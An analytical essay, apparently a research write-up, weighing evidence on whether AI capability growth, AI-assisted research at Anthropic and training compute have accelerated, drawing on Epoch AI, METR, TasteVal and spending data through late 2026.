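Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split, which fits separate trends to reasoning models and other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several curves with a smoothly rising pace also did well on individual measures, so the evidence that growth accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of acceleration. The split also had an advantage because it used each model's type, which the other curves did not, and the researchers drew the distinction after reasoning models had already proved successful.

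On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have worked especially hard on these subjects, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

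A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from September 1, 2026, fitted straight lines to the ECI scores of record-setting models. Scores rose by 14 points a year across thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and by 6 points a year across ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The faster pace had therefore held for nearly two years, with no obvious further change. METR has since used much of that period as a baseline in its study of Anthropic, which compares the company's current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

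Extending the reasoning line to November 9, 2026 gives a score of about 168 for a record-setting model released that day, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, the top of that range. One model at the edge of the range is weak evidence against the line, especially since Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as new results come in.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task. The success rate p on a task that takes a person time t should follow

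p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where β says how steeply success falls with length and h is the time horizon at 50 percent success. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, except that METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch and the ECI infers it from the models' scores.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of ninety minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours or can do half of everything a person does in that time. The test tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and both the people and the models start without the background that an employee would have.

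*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the faster doubling time may have been four months. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks.

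| Estimate | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |

The trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, includes the fast recent years, so progress before 2024 must have been slower than that. Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the estimated growth from 10-fold to 17-fold a year.

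Epoch AI found a break in METR's series, which it dated to October 2024. The pace rose by 40 percent, a smaller increase than in the ECI.

METR's figures also show the lull. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, the time horizon rose from 0.6 to 5.4 minutes, doubling about every four months. By April 2024 the record had reached only 8.6 minutes. Measuring the trend from 2024 therefore means starting from a low point, which makes the growth since then look more exceptional. The figures for the oldest models are less reliable because they depend on tasks that take people seconds or a few minutes.

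The speed of recent progress has a precedent in the spurt before GPT-4, but on both measures that spurt lasted little more than a year, whereas the current fast period had lasted more than two years by late 2026. This longer duration is the best reason to think that 2024 brought more than a recovery. Still, it is hard to judge what is normal from only one earlier spurt and one lull.

The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the smooth trend suggests. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. The top of that interval is about three and a half doublings above the bottom, or fourteen months of progress at four months per doubling. Because all the models attempt the same tasks, part of the error affects them all alike, so the slope of the trend is more certain than any single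 point on it.

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January doubling times predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short. But the cut is only about a quarter of a doubling, compared with about eight doublings in two years at an 89-day pace.

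A more serious problem was that too few tasks were long enough to measure the most capable models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could therefore no longer use these tasks to tell whether the trend was speeding up or slowing down.

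METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations relevant to speeding up AI research. The update includes much longer tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is almost the same as the January estimate from the old tasks. The fast pace seems to have continued through 2026, though it was slower than one doubling every 89 days.

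### What could explain the change

Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration. They led the ECI from September 2024, and the trend lines in Epoch AI's later analysis show them ahead of other models and improving faster. But the best-fitting break came in April, five months before the first reasoning model, which counts against this explanation.

Some of that gap could come from how the researchers fitted the break. Their two lines had to meet, so the fit could show a change in slope but not a jump. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the line for reasoning models starts nearly five points above the line for other models. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A fit with connected lines has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level in time, so it dates the break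 too early.

A second possible cause is a doubtful date. The data for the original search include only one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later data include two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. But replacing the doubtful record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, moves the best corner only to mid-May.

There are also signs that capability growth sped up before reasoning models arrived. On Epoch AI's later scores, the best non-reasoning model gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The single trend line through non-reasoning models, at 6 points a year, therefore averages a nearly flat year and a steep one. Reasoning models can't explain the part of this speed-up that came before September 2024, and they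 seem to have added to a recovery that was already under way.

Reinforcement learning might explain more of the acceleration. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more of it in the same few months they introduced reasoning models and let models use more computing power on each answer. This makes the effects of the three changes hard to separate. Non-reasoning models could have benefited from reinforcement learning too, though benchmark scores alone can't show whether they did.

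If reinforcement learning is the main cause, progress should have sped up most where a computer can check the answer. WeirdML V2 fits this prediction, with the reservations already given. In METR's new tests, models did worse on work that requires judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are for models in 2026, and without scores from earlier years we can't tell whether progress on such work sped up in 2024.

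Records of how AI agents perform on real work are just as short. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. As Naam has argued, this is far below what one would expect from METR's time horizons, but the gain over seven months is large. Because the figures start in 2026, they can't show whether growth sped up in 2024.

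The choice of benchmarks could also explain the apparent acceleration. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If developers began to train mainly for the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, scores would rise faster even if general ability did not. METR's time-horizon series is only a partial check on this, because it also consists mostly of well-defined technical tasks. The ECI method's capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), so the two measures are not fully independent evidence. Whether a fault common to both sets of tests could make both series speed up is discussed later, under common causes.

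The product of two S-curves that Ge and colleagues proposed offers a less dramatic reading of the whole episode. Their formula is

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The estimated inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains in base ability were running out, and it would soon level off too. The statistical model fitted the existing time horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, but it has more parameters, and the researchers had no later data to test it on.

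Their forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026 and flattened after that. Actual progress exceeded both curves well before July. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times what seven-month doublings would have predicted from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week. So the estimated dates for the slowdown were wrong, or at least much too early.

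The idea behind the model could still be right if the turning point comes later. Gains from reasoning may yet level off. If they did and no new source of progress replaced them, the years since 2024 would look like a long, gradual level shift. The first sign would be a drop in ECI points gained per year, which the scores up to November 2026 don't show.

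## Whether capability growth sped up again in late 2025

On the public ECI, the faster pace of 2024 lasted for two years with no obvious further change. Most of the evidence for a second speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, that uses some private benchmarks and includes unreleased models. In April 2026 one new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above Anthropic's previous trend. In November METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

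### One model above the line

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a technical report published with the model, describes a straight line through the AECI scores of eight record-setting Anthropic models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, equal to about five months of growth at that rate.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, has a bigger number in its title because it counts all the progress since Opus 4.6, including the two months between the models. It converts the gain into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. The top of METR's interval for an early version of the newer model was 55 hours, so the 87-hour figure is probably too high, although METR's tasks were too short to measure the model well.

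One model is not enough to tell whether the slope changed. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025, its best model six months later would have been 6.8 points above the old trend line, close to where Mythos Preview was. A one-off jump of 5.8 points in April would have looked almost the same. The difference would be clearer by October 2026, when a doubled pace would put the best model 13.6 points above the old line and a one-off jump would still leave it 5.8 points above.

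Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Mythos is a larger model than the Opus series, so Opus 4.7 is probably the fairer comparison with Anthropic's earlier models. Its score suggests that at a given size, Anthropic was still improving at its old pace in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's calculation of the slope leaves out Opus 4.7 because it includes only models that beat the previous best.

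The obvious explanation for the jump is that Mythos is a bigger model. Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that its performance is roughly what one would expect from a bigger model, but that being able to make models bigger again is effectively a break in the trend. Todd was more cautious and thought the jump might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

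Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind Mythos Preview's advances and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly, though it said it could not publish the supporting details. If Anthropic was right, Mythos Preview is poor evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, and any such effect would have to appear in later models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

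METR was able to study those later models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

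AECI scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old slope was 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project came to hold this view, though they still disagreed significantly.

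The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says nearly all the versions gave roughly a doubling. The interval also makes the result look more certain than it is if the analysts chose October 2025 as the starting date because the line seemed to bend there.

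Much of the evidence comes from three unreleased models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and says they finished training between July and October 2026. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a ratio of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 because it added data from new models that Anthropic had not released. This increase is small, but the new models also help distinguish a single jump from a change of slope, which is more important. Zvi argues that a single jump at Mythos no longer fits the scores once the unreleased models are included.

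Unreleased models also need careful dating. Outsiders date a model by its release, but an unreleased model has only the date it finished training or the date staff began using it. If the last model in a one-year series were dated two months too early compared with the rest, the gain would really have taken fourteen months, and a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Dating all the models the same way avoids this problem.

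Rodriguez reports a different correction from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that allowing for the jump reduces the ratio to about 1.4. A rough calculation gives about 1.5. At 1.9 times the old pace of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 26 points in a year, and subtracting the 5.8-point jump leaves about 20. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had allowed it to publish, but not the main reason for its conclusion.

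The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. Infobae notes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace were 17 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.5.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up. If a company starts the year six points behind a frontier that rises 14 points, and ends the year level with it, the company gains 20 points without moving the frontier. Another possible reason is that rival developers had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Their earlier records would then be too high, making later progress look smaller than it was.

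Naam had already made the first argument about Mythos, which by his calculation took Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Zvi preferred to compare Mythos only with earlier Claude models, because it probably shares the weaknesses that held down their benchmark scores. That is a good reason when measuring Anthropic's own progress, but a claim about AI as a whole requires comparing Mythos with all companies' models, because a company can double its pace just by catching up with its rivals.

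| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, AECI with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, treating Mythos as a one-off jump | about 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

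All the estimates are above 1, but they share many of the same models and test scores, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies would be.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but its growth rate did not rise enough to explain the change. This does not fully answer Ord, because a company can give one model an unusually large share of its compute while its total compute keeps growing at the same rate.

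METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how people made the advances behind Mythos. A new training method or a hiring spree could have started the speed-up, with AI assistance sustaining it later. Researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, but they saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

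According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This could be true even if METR is right about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Their finding is harder to reconcile with METR's 80 percent. The two sides may disagree partly because an economist can count the cost of running AI agents as spending, while METR would count the resulting speed-up as AI's contribution.

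Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, roughly double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only 1.85 times as fast.

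People also misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, METR found that using AI made tasks take open-source software developers 19 percent longer. In February, METR (2026) reported follow-up results. Among developers who took part again, AI cut the time by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers saved only an estimated 4 percent, and that interval also included zero. The true gains could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most tended to drop out of the experiment. METR still warned that self-reported speed-ups can be quite unreliable. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

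Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The 80 percent is therefore an informed guess by people who saw the data, and other readers cannot test it.

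Outsiders can partly check the overall pace. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. His change of mind suggests that METR's case looks strong to a specialist, but it adds no new data.

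Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, it said the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, only just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

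In a later filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had crossed the line, based partly on what it expected from its next models. A company about to sell shares has a reason to appear to be advancing quickly, but this admission also committed Anthropic to costly precautions. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its own pace.

### A sharper break in research skill

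If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be getting better at the decisions researchers make. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this by measuring how well models design experiments and learn from the results, which the paper calls experimental taste.

Each of their eight tasks is a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A second AI model, the same one for everybody, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI. This limits how much programming skill affects the score. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each attempt 40 hours of chip time and recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt was the baseline.

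The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4's was about 0.03.

A single straight line fit the logarithms of the multipliers poorly (R² = 0.82). Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break at an unknown date and found one at December 11, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fitting a separate line to each side of the break raised R² to 0.96. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated by simulation that a break this clear would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, even allowing for the search over dates.

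But the result rests on few models. Jaffe and Sherburn tested twenty and left three out of the fits because they were not at the frontier when released. They estimated two slopes, two starting levels and the date of the break from the other seventeen. The interval for the doubling time is 6.6 to 54 months before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 months after it. If the true values were 6.6 and 5.0 months, the pace would have risen by only about a third.

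Part of the change may also have been a jump. Opus 5.5's multiplier was about 85 times GPT-4's, a difference of 6.4 doublings. Doubling every 14 months up to December 2025 and then every 3 months until September 2026 would account for only about 5.3 of them. The remaining doubling could be scatter around the two trend lines or a jump between them.

The strongest reason for caution is a second measure from the same experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn's performance multiplier, which compares the model's final result with the expert's regardless of how quickly the model reached it. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (p = 0.12). It can differ from the compute multiplier because research runs often improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose the expert gets 90 percent of the way to the final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that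 ends at 90 percent has a compute multiplier of 0.5, while a model that matches the expert only at the end of the 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, so an 11 percent better result doubles the compute multiplier.

The compute multiplier is arguably the better guide to whether AI will speed up AI research, because laboratories never have enough chips for all the experiments they want to run. But it does not show that the quality of the models' research suddenly began to improve nearly five times as fast. The models' ability to predict the outcomes of experiments also improved fairly steadily. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The best models succeeded by tuning, combining and adapting known methods, and the researchers warn that progress could slow if further gains require more original ideas.

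Some of the gain might come from spending more on each model's thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by an estimated 38 percent, at 53 percent higher cost. That increase equals about six weeks of progress at the new pace, but the interval around the estimate included zero gain.

### Short tasks in real research

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a working laboratory. He puts the 80 percent time horizon for real research work at 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he extrapolates from benchmark scores instead, he gets roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

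The gaps arise partly because METR times skilled people who may never have worked on the project, while an expert who knows it well can be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four. The rest presumably comes from vague instructions, faulty tools and other everyday problems of office work, although Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for some of them.

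A large gap alone is not evidence about acceleration, because if real tasks were always 1/33 as long as benchmark tasks, both lengths would double equally often. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. But this comparison covers only a few months, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. Employees may also give a better model harder work, which would hold down its measured success rate. OpenAI's series starts in January 2026, so it provides no earlier growth rate for comparison.

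Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. The compute multiplier fell by about half for Claude Opus 5.0 and by slightly more for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Because the declines were similar, the test provided no evidence that progress was slower on less tidy work. Four tasks and two models are too few to be conclusive, and a hidden scoring method is only one of the difficulties of real research.

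Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. METR studied only Anthropic and limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace on tasks that are easy to score, while AI at OpenAI and Google improved more slowly on everyday research.

### One company or the whole frontier

Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the public scores of reasoning models rose by 14 points a year until September 2026. If the best models had started improving twice as fast in October 2025, they would have scored about 13 points above that line by September 2026, but their scores were far lower.

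A smaller speed-up is still possible. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a convenient starting point because its score is fixed at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 fifteen months later, a gain of about 19 points a year, which is nearly 1.4 times the slope of the old line. Ending with GPT-6 Astra's 169 instead gives about 1.25 times. Two models are a poor basis for a slope, and Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the range consistent with the old line, so these ratios are more likely to be too high than too low.

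TasteVal's results also imply that ECI scores rose about 1.4 times as fast after December 2025 as before. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Given their doubling times of 14 and 3 months, ECI scores would have risen by about 13.5 points a year before the break and 18.4 after it. By this calculation, most of the break in TasteVal came from models gaining more experimental taste with each ECI point, and only a small part from a faster rise in general capability. The calculation uses some of the same models and ECI scores as the others and is subject to TasteVal's wide margins of error.

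Progress at the frontier as a whole may have sped up by 25% or 40% since late 2025, though a steady trend remains possible. Anthropic very probably sped up by more than that, and some catching up would explain the larger increase. We cannot tell from these records whether Anthropic's AI caused most of its gain, because a company can rise faster than its old trend either by catching up or by accelerating its own research.

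The two explanations imply different gains from now on. If Anthropic was only catching up, its gains should fall back towards the old frontier rate of 14 points a year once it leads, because it will have no gap left to close. If AI assistance caused the doubling, Anthropic should keep gaining about 26 points a year or more even while it leads. OpenAI's and Google's models should also begin to improve faster, because those companies use AI in their research too.

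## Compute: fast growth at a nearly constant rate

Compute has the longest record of the three AI series. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but compute growth could still have changed pace across the industry. Whether it did depends partly on the measure used. "Compute" can mean the operations used to train the largest model, the world's stock of AI chips, the size of the largest data centre, or company spending on chips and buildings. If a company doubles its chips and uses the new ones to serve customers, its spending and chip stock rise while its largest training run stays the same size.

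### Four growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives current rates for training compute and data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is the main source for chips and capital spending. Both count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed.

| Quantity | Latest growth | Earlier growth | Pace |
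|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5-fold a year since 2020 | about 4-fold a year, 2010 to 2022 | held, as far as anyone can tell |
| World stock of AI chips | 3-fold in 2025 | roughly 4-fold in 2024 | fallen |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | no comparable record | held |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | about 70 percent a year, with similar plans for 2026 | about 70 percent a year | held |

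The 90 percent interval for growth in training compute is four- to sixfold a year. The estimated rate hardly changes when Epoch AI tracks the top five, ten or fifteen models, or starts the series in 2017, 2018 or 2019. The earlier estimate of fourfold growth comes from a broader set of notable models, so the difference between fourfold and fivefold is not evidence that growth has sped up.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year before. The chips added in 2025 had 2.7 times the computing power of those added in 2024, which implies that the stock roughly quadrupled in 2024 and that its growth has since slowed. Growth in quarterly additions has also slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold now. If additions grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically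 significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

The surge of 2023 is the best candidate for a recent break in any of these records. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year, after the release of ChatGPT, and then grew about 70 percent a year. That looks more like a one-time jump in sales than a lasting rise in their growth rate. The stock of Nvidia computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, while the stock from all major chip designers has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two series cover different companies, but they suggest that growth rose with the surge, though it has been coming down since.

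The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The trend line Epoch AI fitted in June 2026 gives about 1.3 million H100-equivalents when extended to early November. The record holder at that point, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated 1.5 million, so the pace had held. The growth rate is uncertain because there are only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data centres' sizes and opening dates within plausible limits, the rate ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year.

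Epoch AI does not expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A chart drawn in the summer of 2027 could therefore show a stall, and one drawn six months later could show a sudden take-off, even though the average pace had barely changed.

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity as electrical power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Electrical power roughly tripled each year, and computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt. If outside forecasts of five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026 are right, electrical power would grow 2.5- to 3-fold that year, no faster than before.

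### The break around 2010

Researchers have reported changes of pace in training compute before. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated from 15 systems that it had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

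Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months (95 percent interval 17 to 29) up to 2010 and every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9) from then to 2022, excluding the very largest models. Annual growth rose from about 1.5-fold to 4.3-fold. The gap between the intervals is much too large to be noise. There was no visible jump in the level of compute, and the slopes are almost the same whether the new era is dated from 2010 or 2012. The growth rate clearly changed, although nobody can date the change to a single year.

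The third era is more doubtful. Starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Sevilla and colleagues treated these as a separate trend, which would make 2015 a jump in the level of compute. But they picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff to match, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

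Compute for their large models also appeared to grow more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months, but there were only 16 of these models. For record-setting models alone, the doubling time after 2015 was about a year with AlphaGo Zero and a related program included, and about seven and a half months without them. There are so few record-setting models that leaving out two can change whether growth appears to have slowed or stayed steady.

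Later data support the steady trend. In 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year among notable models, frontier models, language models and the top models of leading companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The slower growth among large models did not last, and no second change comparable to the one around 2010 has appeared.

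Journalists still describe this as acceleration. Buntz (2025), in *AI's great compression*, says Stanford University's yearly AI Index shows a field "accelerating at a startling pace". But he also writes that training compute used to double every three to four months and now doubles about every five, which taken literally would be a slowdown.

### Record spending and rising rents in 2026

The largest cloud companies' plans for 2026 imply that their capital spending will grow by about 70 percent, roughly the same rate as before. The case for a recent acceleration is based mainly on the amounts being spent. Total capital spending on AI was heading for nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and the largest cloud companies planned to spend far more than in 2025. But spending that grows exponentially at a steady rate also rises by a record amount every year.

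The rise in computing rental prices is harder to dismiss. Todd notes that the price of renting a given amount of computing power had been falling by about 30 percent a year, then rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. That left it about 46 percent above the old trend.

Higher rents mean that demand has outgrown supply. If the supply of chips had suddenly accelerated while demand kept its old pace, rents would have fallen faster than before. Epoch AI's May estimates, listed in *Our latest work*, also show demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rising rents are evidence of a change in how much people use AI. They may lead companies to build more later, but they don't show that compute growth had sped up.

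One supplier's surge in shipments in the third quarter of 2026 is compatible with no change in the industry's growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and they were more powerful. The whole industry sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from there, they would rise by about 1.6 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is more than Broadcom's increase of 1 million.

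### Why spending and computing power diverge

The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars to adjust for inflation.

| Year | Spending on chips | Growth in spending | Rise in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
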